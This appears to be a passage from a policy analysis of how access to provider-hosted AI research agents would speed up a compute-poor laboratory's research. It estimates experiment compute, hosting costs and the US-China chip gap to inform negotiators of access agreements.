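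Newer models do better. In later results from Prime Intellect, Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between a baseline of 3,290 steps and the human record of 2,600, while Opus 4.8 closed 39%. Fable 5 made half of its progress on the first day and the rest over the next week or so. This fits TasteVal's finding that models are improving quickly, but it doesn't give a value for B, because the results are in training steps and days, not the chip time used for each improvement.

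In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (May 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had agents write whole computer science papers, from the first idea to the final draft. They repeated the work on eight topics with faster chips, using OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4. AI reviewers who could inspect the code and data gave these papers an average of 4.26 out of 10, compared with 4.50 for the papers produced with a single A6000, an older and slower chip. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was the agent's ability to design experiments, not compute.

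The evidence for this is thin. It rests on one agent and 24 papers, and the study is inconsistent about whether the faster setup had one H100 or eight. Scores fell on four topics, rose on three and stayed the same on one. But the conclusion is plausible for GPT-5.4, which had a B of only 0.21 on TasteVal. Codex planned fewer than six experiments per paper on average. An agent that plans so few has little use for faster chips, so it might do as well in a poor laboratory as in a rich one. A better agent would have more good experiments to run, so a shortage of chips would hold it back more.

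### From one chip to near-frontier experiments

An agent that gets twice as much research out of one H100 may not get twice as much out of a near-frontier experiment. Ideas from small experiments can be useful in large models. For example, a human contributor to the NanoGPT speedrun invented Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. But METR warns that tricks that help only small models probably won't transfer, and none of the agents' contributions was comparable to Muon.

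Agents also have less compute to save on large experiments, since most bugs are fixed before these run. Feedback from large experiments is slower too. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments in 40 chip-hours, so it could correct a bad guess within a couple of hours. But METR notes that researchers may not know how well a pre-training method works on a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on compute.

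But a run that costs millions of dollars justifies far more thought than one that costs five dollars. An agent that stopped one large failing run early could save more chip time than all of TasteVal used. Better extrapolation from small runs could also make some large ones unnecessary.

But small runs may understate the value of ideas like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Davidson points out that if much of the progress depends on algorithms that emerge only at new scales, progress could be much slower without growth in training compute. However, METR found no foreseeable bottleneck at Anthropic, which counts against this.

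A recipient's overall B depends on how it divides its chip time. Let f be the share of experiment compute that goes to small tests, and suppose that agents improve the small tests and large experiments by different amounts. If the laboratory keeps the same mix of experiments, then

B = 1 / (f / B(small) + (1 − f) / B(large))

The table sets B(small) to TasteVal's 2.3 and B(large) to 1, which assumes that agents save nothing on large experiments.

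| Share of compute in small tests | Overall B | Overall B if small tests became free |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 5 |

A recipient that builds small models could therefore come close to the measured 2.3 if its goals are as clear as TasteVal's. One that uses most of its experiment compute on models near the frontier would gain little unless agents also improve its large experiments or let it replace some of them with small ones.

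TasteVal comes closest to testing scale in its check on shorter runs, where Opus 5.5's B stays between 2.0 and 2.4 with anything from 10 to 40 hours of chip time. That is only a fourfold range, all on one chip. A provider could extend the check by giving the same tasks to agents and experts with 1, 8 and 64 chips, then testing whether the winning ideas still work in a much larger model. If B fell steadily as the experiments grew, chips would still limit a recipient trying to catch up with the frontier. If B stayed at 2 or more, a provider would have to treat access to its agents as equivalent to doubling the recipient's experiment compute, in addition to the labor the agents supply.

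## Counting the compute that provider-hosted agents bring

TasteVal's budget of 40 chip-hours covers the chip that runs the experiments, but not the chips that run the agent. Jaffe and Sherburn did not limit how many tokens each model could generate while it planned and read results. A laboratory that runs its own agents needs chips for both the agents and their experiments.

Let C be the chips a recipient has for research, and t the share of them that runs agents. Its experiment compute is then

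K = (1 − t) × C

If a provider hosts the agents instead, the recipient uses none of its own compute for thinking, so K equals C. Hosting therefore multiplies experiment compute by 1/(1 − t), where t is the share the recipient would otherwise use for thinking. If that share is half, experiment compute doubles. Access to hosted agents thus lets a recipient import inference compute without importing chips.

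Provider-hosted agents add to a recipient's experiment compute (K) only if the recipient would otherwise have run agents on its own chips. A laboratory that runs no agents already uses all its chips for experiments, so the imported compute adds only to its cognitive labor (L), and adding it to K as well would count it twice. But if a laboratory runs an open model such as Kimi K3 on 2,000 of its 10,000 chips, switching to hosted agents gives it better agents and frees those 2,000 chips for experiments, which raises K by 25%.

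### What the thinking costs

Jaffe and Sherburn put the average cost of an Opus 5.5 run at $282, including chip time at $2.50 an hour. Forty hours on an H100 cost $100, which leaves about $182 for the models that designed, coded and checked the experiments. An average expert run cost $9,123 on the same basis. Nearly all of that was salary, which at $119 an hour covers roughly 75 hours of an expert's time.

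To keep 10,000 H100s busy with experiments of this kind, a recipient would have to start 6,000 runs a day. That would take more than 50,000 human experts working eight hours a day. A laboratory with a small staff could do it with agents, but at these prices it would pay about $1.1 million a day in model fees, more than the $600,000 a day it would pay to rent the chips.

The $182 could fall substantially. When Opus 4.8 did both the research and the coding, model fees averaged $101 a run instead of $190, with about the same efficiency. In early tests, Jaffe and Sherburn also cut the research model's fees to about a fifth, with no loss of performance, by using caching better. With caching, the host stores text the model has already processed and charges less when the next request repeats it.

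Caching saves so much because agents reread far more than they write. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) tested AI hardware by replaying recorded coding sessions, in which the median input was 88,000 tokens and the median output was 413. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At full price, a request with the median input and output would cost 36 cents. If 95% of the input repeated earlier text and was billed at a tenth of the input price, the request would cost 6 cents.

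Some agent work is cheaper still. Sacra reports that about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological datasets. Even if every token had cost $50 per million, the output price of the more expensive Fable 5.1, the total would have been $10,500, or about 50 cents per agent per hour.

### Running agents on 10,000 chips

Token prices include the provider's margin, so they are an uncertain guide to the chips an agent needs. Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's compute bill was $8.9 billion, and that less than a third of that went to serving customers. Each dollar of sales therefore took less than 18 cents of compute. On that basis, $182 of tokens takes at most $33 of Anthropic's compute, and $33 would rent an H100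 for 13 hours. The full $182 would rent one for 73 hours.

A recipient with older chips could not run agents as cheaply as Anthropic does. Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's newer B300 gave 12 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 on one open model, Qwen3.5. If all of Anthropic's chips were as efficient as the B300, replacing $33 of its compute would take about 160 hours on an H100. The thinking in one TasteVal run would then take a recipient between 13 and 160 H100-hours, on top of the 40 for testing. The face-value figure of 73 is a reasonable middle guess.

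Throughput tests give another estimate. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 coding sessions at once with DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B300s, or 48 per chip. The B300 delivers twelve times the H100's performance per dollar and also costs more, which suggests that an H100 could run at most four sessions. Larger models allow fewer sessions per chip. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, a size Quilici and colleagues consider similar to that of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. At four bits per parameter, storing Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 18 H100s before any agent started work.

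The number of agents a recipient can fit on its chips also depends on how fast each one runs. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that counts how many agents a system can run at 20, 60 or 180 tokens per second each. At a slower speed, a recipient could fit more agents, but each would do less work in a day.

The table shows what different numbers of agents would take from a recipient with 10,000 H100-class chips. It uses four agents per chip as an optimistic figure and one per chip as a rough guess for a larger or faster model.

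| Agents running at once | Chips for thinking, four agents per chip | Experiment compute multiplied by hosting | Chips for thinking, one agent per chip | Experiment compute multiplied by hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 1.03 | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 4,000 | 1.7 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 1.25 | 8,000 | 5.0 |

OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of inference a day, which helps show which rows are realistic. If a recipient had 300 researchers who each used $600 of inference a day through agents, the total would be $180,000 a day, enough to rent 3,000 H100s. Hosting would then multiply the recipient's experiment compute by 1.4.

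How much experiment compute a recipient gains from hosting depends as much on the size of its experiments as on the number of researchers. In TasteVal, where each agent had one chip, inference made up about 65% of the cost of a run. If a recipient did only this kind of work, hosting would give it 2.8 times the experiment compute it would have if it paid for its own inference at the same prices. In METR's speedrun experiment, where each agent had 32 chips, inference made up only 10 to 30% of the cost of most runs, so hosting would multiply experiment compute by only 1.1 to 1.4. Near-frontier experiments use far more chips, so a recipient trying to match the frontier would gain little experiment compute from hosting, while one working on small models could gain a lot.

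### When local agents would slow research down

A recipient with 1% of a leading developer's chips and a tenth of its cognitive labor has a tenth of the developer's compute per unit of labor, the same ratio as the example recipient in the earlier calculations. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had the equivalent of at least one million H100s and OpenAI about 1.7 million. A recipient with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s therefore has at most 1% of Anthropic's stock.

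The table shows how that recipient's uplift from ten times the labor varies with where the agents run. It excludes any improvement in how efficiently the agents use experiments.

| σ | Provider-hosted agents | Local agents on a quarter of the chips | Local agents on half of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.71 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

If σ is 0.71 and the agents needed for ten times the labor take up half the recipient's chips, the recipient does less research than it did with no agents, because it gives up experiments for labor that it cannot fully use. A sensible recipient would run fewer agents. If a provider hosts the agents, the recipient doesn't face this trade-off and can keep adding agents as long as each one helps even slightly.

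Hosting therefore matters most where the shortage of chips seemed to offer the most protection. At a σ of 0.5, hosted agents add only 9% to the pace of research, but running the same agents on half the recipient's own chips would cut that pace by 45%. A negotiator who has seen a compute-poor laboratory gain little from open models on its own chips should not assume that it would gain as little from hosted ones.

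### How leading developers divide their compute

Leading developers have to make the same split on a much larger scale. The Epoch AI accounts that gave staff's share of spending also show how much compute goes to serving customers.

| Developer and period | Research and development compute | Inference compute for customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
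| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Anthropic figures come from press reports, so they are less certain than the other two. Anthropic's research share seems to have risen since. According to the company's own filing, serving customers accounted for less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of 2026.

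None of these figures separates the chips used to test ideas from those used to run research agents. Cunningham and colleagues treat the two as distinct inputs to research, but they found no data on how much of any laboratory's research budget goes to running agents. A recipient with hosted agents can use all of its own research chips for experiments and training. If a leading developer uses a fifth of its research chips to run agents, it has only four-fifths left for that work, so the recipient's disadvantage in experiment compute is smaller than its disadvantage in total research compute.

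Supplying the inference would take a small share of a large provider's compute. Suppose a recipient with 10,000 chips spent $600,000 a day on hosted agents, as much as its chips would cost to rent. Over six months it would buy about $110 million of tokens. At Anthropic's ratio of compute to sales, serving those tokens would take at most $20 million of compute, less than 1% of what Anthropic used to serve customers in the first half of 2026.

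The chips still have other uses. Anthropic's prospectus calls the market for compute "intensely competitive" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Sacra reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third, mainly because it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. A provider that is short of chips might therefore have to take some from its own research to host a recipient's agents.

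How much compute provider-hosted agents take from the provider's own research depends partly on where they run. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may be unable to move that capacity to research. Agents hosted there may take no compute from the provider's own research.

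Hosting is also likely to get cheaper relative to other uses of chips. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Newer chips are especially good at running agents. A recipient that keeps its old H100s gets none of this improvement on its own hardware, but it benefits from the provider's new chips whenever it uses a hosted agent.

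### Services that bring experiment compute with them

Everything so far assumes that the provider supplies only the agents' thinking. Several common services also supply chips for testing or training, or do work that the recipient would otherwise run on its own chips. If an access offer includes these services, the recipient's compute is no longer limited to the chips it owns.

Hosted code execution is the most direct way a provider's agents can add to a recipient's compute. Anthropic's Managed Agents service gives an agent a place to run code, edit files and browse the web for $0.08 per session-hour, in addition to token fees. That is about a thirtieth of the price of an H100-hour, so the fee cannot cover a data-center AI chip. But if a provider attached an H100 to each of 1,000 of a recipient's sessions, a recipient with 10,000 chips would have the use of 11,000 and could run some experiments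 entirely on the provider's machines.

Fine-tuning services also provide experiment compute. The recipient uploads examples and the provider trains a copy of its model on them, so each job is a training experiment on the provider's chips. Even without receiving the resulting model, the recipient learns which data and settings worked and can use this in its own training.

A recipient can also buy training data from a model. At Sonnet 5.5's output price of $10 per million tokens, a billion tokens of exercises and worked solutions cost $10,000, or less with a discount for work that can wait. The same money would rent 4,000 H100-hours, which the recipient's cluster supplies in less than half an hour. But the data are worth more than their price suggests, because training on them passes on some of the ability of a model that the recipient may not have had the compute to train.

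The fourth service is grading. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, which a stronger model can assign. Suppose a recipient sends 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens each to Sonnet 5.5 and gets back 100 tokens of assessment for each. This costs $50,000, about as much as renting the recipient's whole cluster for two hours. The compute saved is again modest, but a better grader can make the training run more productive.

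A provider can easily host agents without giving them access to accelerators or fine-tuning. It can restrict hosted code to ordinary processors, or have the agents send their code to the recipient's machines. Sacra describes a science product from Anthropic that already connects models to customers' computing infrastructure. Fine-tuning is a separate service that the provider can decline to offer.

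Data generation and grading are much harder to exclude, because both are ordinary text output. An AI laboratory might train a model on the same thousand worked examples that a hospital might request to train its staff. A provider can cap the volume and look for large batches of similar requests, but a cap low enough to stop all such use would also stop much of the work the access was meant to support.

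Contract terms alone are unlikely to solve this. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of prohibited use that the company still served.

### What the host can control

A provider that hosts a model has much more control than one that hands over the weights. It can record how many tokens each account uses, limit how many agents run at once, and train models to refuse some kinds of research. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 already refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks. The provider can also end access at any time, whereas a recipient with the weights could keep running the model for as long as it had chips.

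However, metering doesn't measure how much research the recipient gets from its use. A spending limit that seems tight may allow about five times as much work once the recipient learns to use caching well. The same limit also allows more work as models improve. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 5.0 could roughly match Opus 5.5 when they forced it to think longer between experiments, but each run then cost 42% more. A budget set for the older model would therefore buy 42% more research of the same quality from the newer one.

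A limit on the number of agents running at once avoids the caching problem, but the recipient can still gain from faster and better agents. If the recipient gets the model through a cloud company, that company must also enforce the limits and be ready to cut off access. The agreement should include these details.

If the provider withdraws the agents, the recipient loses their labor immediately. It must do without them or divert some of its experiment compute to running weaker agents of its own. A laboratory that had reorganized its work around hosted agents might be slower for a while than before it had them. This gives the provider leverage, especially in the first months of an agreement.

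But the recipient keeps what it has learned. If access raises its pace of research to 1.6 times the old pace for two years, it makes as much progress as it would have made in 3.2 years at the old pace. When access is withdrawn, it returns to the old pace but remains 1.2 years ahead of where it would have been. It still has the code, the data and the models it trained, and its staff know which experiments failed. If they also learned from the agents how to design experiments that need less compute, part of the gain in efficiency will last too. The threat of withdrawal weakens further if the recipient uses its progress to build its own research agents.

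## Measuring the recipient's experiment compute

Every calculation so far has used a known value for the recipient's experiment compute, K. A negotiator is more likely to have an estimate of how many AI chips a country holds, which can be far from K. Many of those chips may be used to recommend videos or answer customers' questions, and the recipient may also use chips in other countries. Even an accurate K is of little use unless the negotiator also knows how many researchers share that compute.

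### From a chip count to K

A negotiator can get from one to the other in five steps:

1. Count the installed AI chips by model.
2. Convert them to a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, which is the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100.
3. Add the chips that the recipient rents and those that it doesn't declare.
4. Subtract the chips that serve users or train final models.
5. Divide by the research staff, and compare the result with the same ratio for a leading developer.

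Where no chip count exists, electricity capacity or spending can provide an estimate. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI, which disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025. Given the chips OpenAI was probably using, that came to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or one for every 1.1 kilowatts. OpenAI also reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, enough to rent 730,000 H100s for the full year at $2.50 an hour each. That is plausible for a company that started the year with about 400,000 H100-equivalents and ended it with 1.7 million.

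Compute figures for the recipient and the lab it is compared with have to be from the same date. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so a negotiator who compared a recipient's chips today with OpenAI's six months ago would understate the gap by a factor of about two.

### China's chips

China is the best-documented case, though the data are patchy. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal imports, domestic chips, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use through the cloud. It estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backward from demand and got almost the same number. The two did not compare results until both had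 finished, but the second concedes that both estimates could be wrong by a similar amount.

Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China illegally through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million, excluding chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million already includes smuggled chips, so adding Epoch AI's estimate would count them twice.

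Estimates of the gap between the two countries are similar. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of 7 to 1. Dan Wang also puts the ratio at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) uses 9 to 1. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, projects about 8 to 1 between the countries and about 10 to 1 between their five largest developers.

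None of these national ratios compares research compute alone. According to Epoch AI's figures, even the five best-equipped US developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and outside estimates suggest that Meta used about half of its own to recommend posts and ads in mid-2025. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, presumably has needs similar to Meta's.

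The table shows the steps for China's developers combined and for the five US developers, in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Step | Assumption | China | Five US developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned or rented | ChinaTalk's estimate | 2.8 | |
| Installed and running | 80% | 2.2 | |
| Used for general-purpose AI models | Half | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Used for research and development | 60% | 0.67 | 3.8 |
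| Used for experiments | 90% | 0.60 | 3.4 |

The 80% figure is based on the assumption that chips start work about three months after they are sold. The half is taken from Google and Meta, the 60% is Anthropic's research share in 2025, and the 90% is the estimate for OpenAI in 2024. The US column starts from Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which already leave out most other uses.

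The result is a gap of 5.6 to 1 in experiment compute, with ChinaTalk's range giving between about 3 to 1 and 9 to 1. Little evidence supports the assumption that half of China's chips go to general-purpose AI. If the true share is a quarter, the gap doubles to 11 to 1. The last two percentages don't affect the ratio because they are the same for both sides, but they would if Chinese developers used a larger share of their compute to serve users.

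IFP's ratio of 10 to 1 is higher partly because it compares five developers with five, whereas the Chinese column includes everyone. The gap between two laboratories can be much smaller than the national one. Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which is consistent with 9 to 1 nationally if the US spreads its chips over more laboratories. Parrack guesses that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed at equal model capability, which would mean that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute.

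### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A count of the chips inside China would miss some of the most important ones. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they used remotely. Carnegie thinks Chinese companies probably rent chips in the United States as well, but there is much less information about this.

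The British cloud company Nscale shows why rentals are hard to trace. ByteDance gained access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in an Nscale data center in Norway, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). The customer on paper was Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary that supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US stock listing did not mention ByteDance directly, so someone searching them for Chinese customers could easily have concluded that there were none.

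Nscale's leases to Chinese companies total about $3 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarizes Financial Times reporting. At $2.50 an hour over four years, that sum would rent about 34,000 H100s, or about 1% of ChinaTalk's total for China. But one of these deals can matter a lot to a single developer. Tencent is to use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia, with a combined rated speed equal to that of about 15,000 H100s.

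There is only a loose upper bound on the total compute that Chinese companies rent overseas. The essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts those owned by companies without a cloud business, sold to China, or reserved for leading US developers. This leaves about 9 million for anyone to rent, of which Chinese companies surely use a small part. Subtracting the 2 million implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate from ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, which includes the cloud, would put overseas rental at about 800,000. This figure is a guess because the two estimates use different methods.

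Any such figure may soon be outdated. On November 16, 2026, the United States announced rules to stop overseas data centers with advanced AI chips from supplying companies headquartered in China. If the rules work, a developer that relies on rented chips could lose much of its K, while one that owns its chips would lose nothing.

### Chips that serve users

A developer partly chooses what share of its compute goes to users. Lim (2026) reports in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that in November 2026 DeepSeek began limiting free users of its chatbot to save scarce compute. It cut off long conversations, which take more computing power, and users noticed daily caps and a new limit on message length. The caps show that DeepSeek is short of chips, but also that it can ration users before researchers. Its experiment compute may therefore have shrunk less than the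 complaints suggest.

A Chinese model's popularity is a poor guide to how many chips its developer needs to serve users. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that many Chinese models are free to download and that data centers full of US chips run them for customers. The developer needs no chips of its own for those users. Revenue is also a poor guide. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but people who chat for free use chips without bringing in revenue.

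An access agreement could also change this share, even if it offers no research agents. If the provider's models replace the recipient's own in hospitals and offices, the recipient can move the chips that served those users to research. A developer that uses 40% of its chips to serve users would have 1.67 times as much research compute if all its users switched. MiniMax would have 1.27 times as much, and Z.ai only 1.05 times.

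### Differences between Chinese developers

Company accounts report research spending directly, which makes most of these steps unnecessary. The table converts the research spending in the 2025 accounts of Anthropic, Z.ai and MiniMax to a yearly rate and shows how many H100s the money would rent at $2.50 an hour each. The compute includes final training runs.

| Developer | Research compute per year | H100s it would rent | Research compute per dollar of staff costs |
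|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.1 billion | 187,000 | $1.41 |
| Z.ai | $366 million | 17,000 | $2.54 |
| MiniMax | $189 million | 8,600 | $2.96 |

Anthropic has 11 times the research compute of Z.ai and 22 times that of MiniMax. Tencent's chips in Indonesia alone have almost as much rated power as everything Z.ai used for research in 2025. ByteDance reportedly plans to buy at least 50,000 chips from one Chinese supplier, Iluvatar CoreX (Chen 2026, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*). An average for China would therefore describe none of these companies well. An agreement covering all of China has to allow for the possibility that the government will direct chips to its best laboratory, which could raise that laboratory's K to several times its current value.

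### Chips per researcher

The last column of the table shows why the ratio of chips can mislead. Z.ai has a small fraction of Anthropic's compute, but it buys more compute for each dollar it spends on staff, probably mostly because its pay is lower. If Anthropic's staff costs per employee are five times as high as the Chinese companies', Z.ai has 36% as much research compute per employee as Anthropic, and MiniMax has 42%. If they are ten times as high, the figures are 18% and 21%. In either case, the Chinese companies are much less short of compute than a gap of 11 or 22 to 1 implies.

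This calculation still counts every employee as a researcher. A proper one would count only the people who design and run experiments, but that number is harder to find than a chip count. The errors could be in either direction. For example, Anthropic has a large sales business, so counting only researchers might raise its compute per head by more than Z.ai's.

A shortage of chips also reduces the number of researchers. Wang observes that Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because they can use much more compute there. Each departure raises the recipient's compute per researcher, which makes the recipient look better off even though its research has suffered. A provider's agents would be more useful to such a laboratory than one would expect from its chip count, because they would replace some of the people it lost.

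Labor also includes the agents each side already uses. If agents make a leading developer's staff 2.5 times as productive, the developer has 2.5 times as much labor per chip as its headcount implies. A recipient with no agents and a fifth of the leader's compute per researcher would then have half the leader's compute per unit of labor. Chinese developers have capable agents, so the correction is smaller for them.

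### What rated speed leaves out

The H100-equivalent is based on a chip's peak operations per second. A chip reaches that peak only if its memory and its links to other chips supply data fast enough, and experiments differ in how quickly they need data. IFP found near parity between Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the older H200 on many inference workloads, up to a fivefold advantage for Blackwell on the inference workloads that suit it best, and a 1.5-fold advantage in training. A single conversion rate between the two would be wrong for most of this work.

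The problem is worse for Chinese chips. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of computing power in China by rated speed, but Epoch AI warns in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that real performance may not match. Blablová and Rahman, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that China's top developers still relied mainly on Nvidia chips. If a third of China's rated total came from chips that reach only half their rated speed in experiments, the total would be a fifth too high.

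Chips that are poor at training can still add to experiment compute. The chips ByteDance plans to buy are for inference. If each did a fifth as much work serving users as an H100, 50,000 of them would free the equivalent of 10,000 H100s for research. The count therefore has to start with chip types, because it would be wrong either to add the new chips directly to K or to leave them out.

Near-frontier experiments also need many chips in one place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. A recipient with 100,000 chips spread over twenty sites can run as many small tests as one with the same chips in a single cluster, but large experiments will be much harder. For a recipient trying to match the frontier, the size of the largest cluster may matter more than total national compute.

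### A state with almost no AI industry

The United States and China have received about 82% of the AI compute sold since 2022, leaving 18% for all other countries. Most countries therefore have few chips, but many also have few people who could use them. Even a state with 1% of a leading developer's experiment compute isn't compute-poor if it also has 1% of the developer's labor. At a σ of 0.71, ten times the labor would raise the state's output from 1% of the developer's to about 2.4%.

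A state that has bought a data center but hired hardly anyone would gain more. If it had 1% of the leader's compute and 0.1% of the leader's labor, a tenfold increase in its labor would multiply its output by 4.1, but only to 1% of the leader's output. In practice it might gain less, because the formula assumes that agents can fully replace the missing staff. Someone still has to keep the cluster running, set the agents' goals and notice when their results are wrong.

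Money may also limit such a state less than skill does. Renting 2,000 H100s costs about $44 million a year, which most governments could afford, and few states face the limits on chips that China does. Once agents supply the expertise to use more chips, the state has a reason to rent them, so its small stock today would offer little protection.

### The range to carry forward

If K and labor are both 1 for the leading US developer, and a leading Chinese developer's labor is also 1, a reasonable K for the Chinese developer is 0.2, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. The low end combines IFP's 10-to-1 gap with equal research staffs. The central estimate is close to the 5.6-to-1 ratio calculated above. The high end allows for smaller staffs and for the agents that US developers already use. The recipient in the earlier examples, with a K of 0.1, is therefore about as short of compute as a major Chinese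 developer is likely to be.

This fivefold range affects the uplift less than one might expect. The table shows the uplift from ten times the labor.

| σ | K = 0.1 | K = 0.2 | K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.71 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Uncertainty about σ matters more than uncertainty about K when estimating how much agents add, so a better chip count would improve that estimate only a little. It would help more in estimating how much research the recipient produces before it has any access to agents. At a σ of 0.71, a developer with a K of 0.1 produces about a quarter as much research as the leader without access, while one with a K of 0.5 produces more than two-thirds as much.

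## Checking the model against the record of Chinese labs

At a σ of 0.71, a Chinese developer with a tenth to a fifth of the leader's compute would do about 25 to 40% as much research, so its AI models should fall further behind every year. Yet the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones. Either chips limit research less than the model implies, or Chinese developers are also getting results from outside their own experiments.

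Visitors on a tour of 14 Chinese AI and robotics laboratories heard at every meeting, including the one at DeepSeek, that the laboratory didn't have enough compute. The shortage meant fewer experiments and smaller models. Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic, of the newsletter Exponential View, described the tour in an essay that appeared in translation as Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026).

### What a shortage of chips should do

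If labor and compute are strict complements, a lab with a tenth of the leader's chips improves its algorithms at a tenth of the leader's pace, however good its staff are. In four years it makes as much algorithmic progress as the leader makes in less than five months. Its models fall behind by slightly less than this implies, because their capability also depends on training compute, which both labs keep adding.

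If the leader's training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and its algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, the rates given earlier, its effective compute grows almost 13-fold a year. Suppose a follower had equally good algorithms four years ago, has had as many researchers as the leader since then, and has borrowed nothing. With a tenth of the chips and a σ of zero, the follower would now have about 420 times less effective compute than the leader, which puts it 29 months behind.

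The table shows the same calculation for other values of σ. The last row shows the case where the follower immediately gets every algorithm the leader finds, so only the gap in training compute remains.

| σ | Months behind with a tenth of the chips | Months behind with a fifth of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 29 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 21 |
| 0.71 | 26 | 19 |
| 1 | 24 | 18 |
| ∞ (perfect substitutes) | 20 | 15 |
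| Any value, all algorithms borrowed | 11 | 8 |

A fifth of the chips is probably the fairer average for the period, since Azhar and Petrovic put the US lead in compute at three to one in 2023 and nearly eight to one by early 2026. In both columns, borrowing makes a bigger difference than σ.

### How far behind the models are

The smallest recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which covers models whose weights anyone can download. For each one, Raschka looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. The best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3, the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025.

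Most other estimates are larger. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the lag had averaged 4 months since January. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about 8 months behind. DeepSeek's own paper on the model gave a lag of 3 to 6 months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity in October. On a joint US and British test in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

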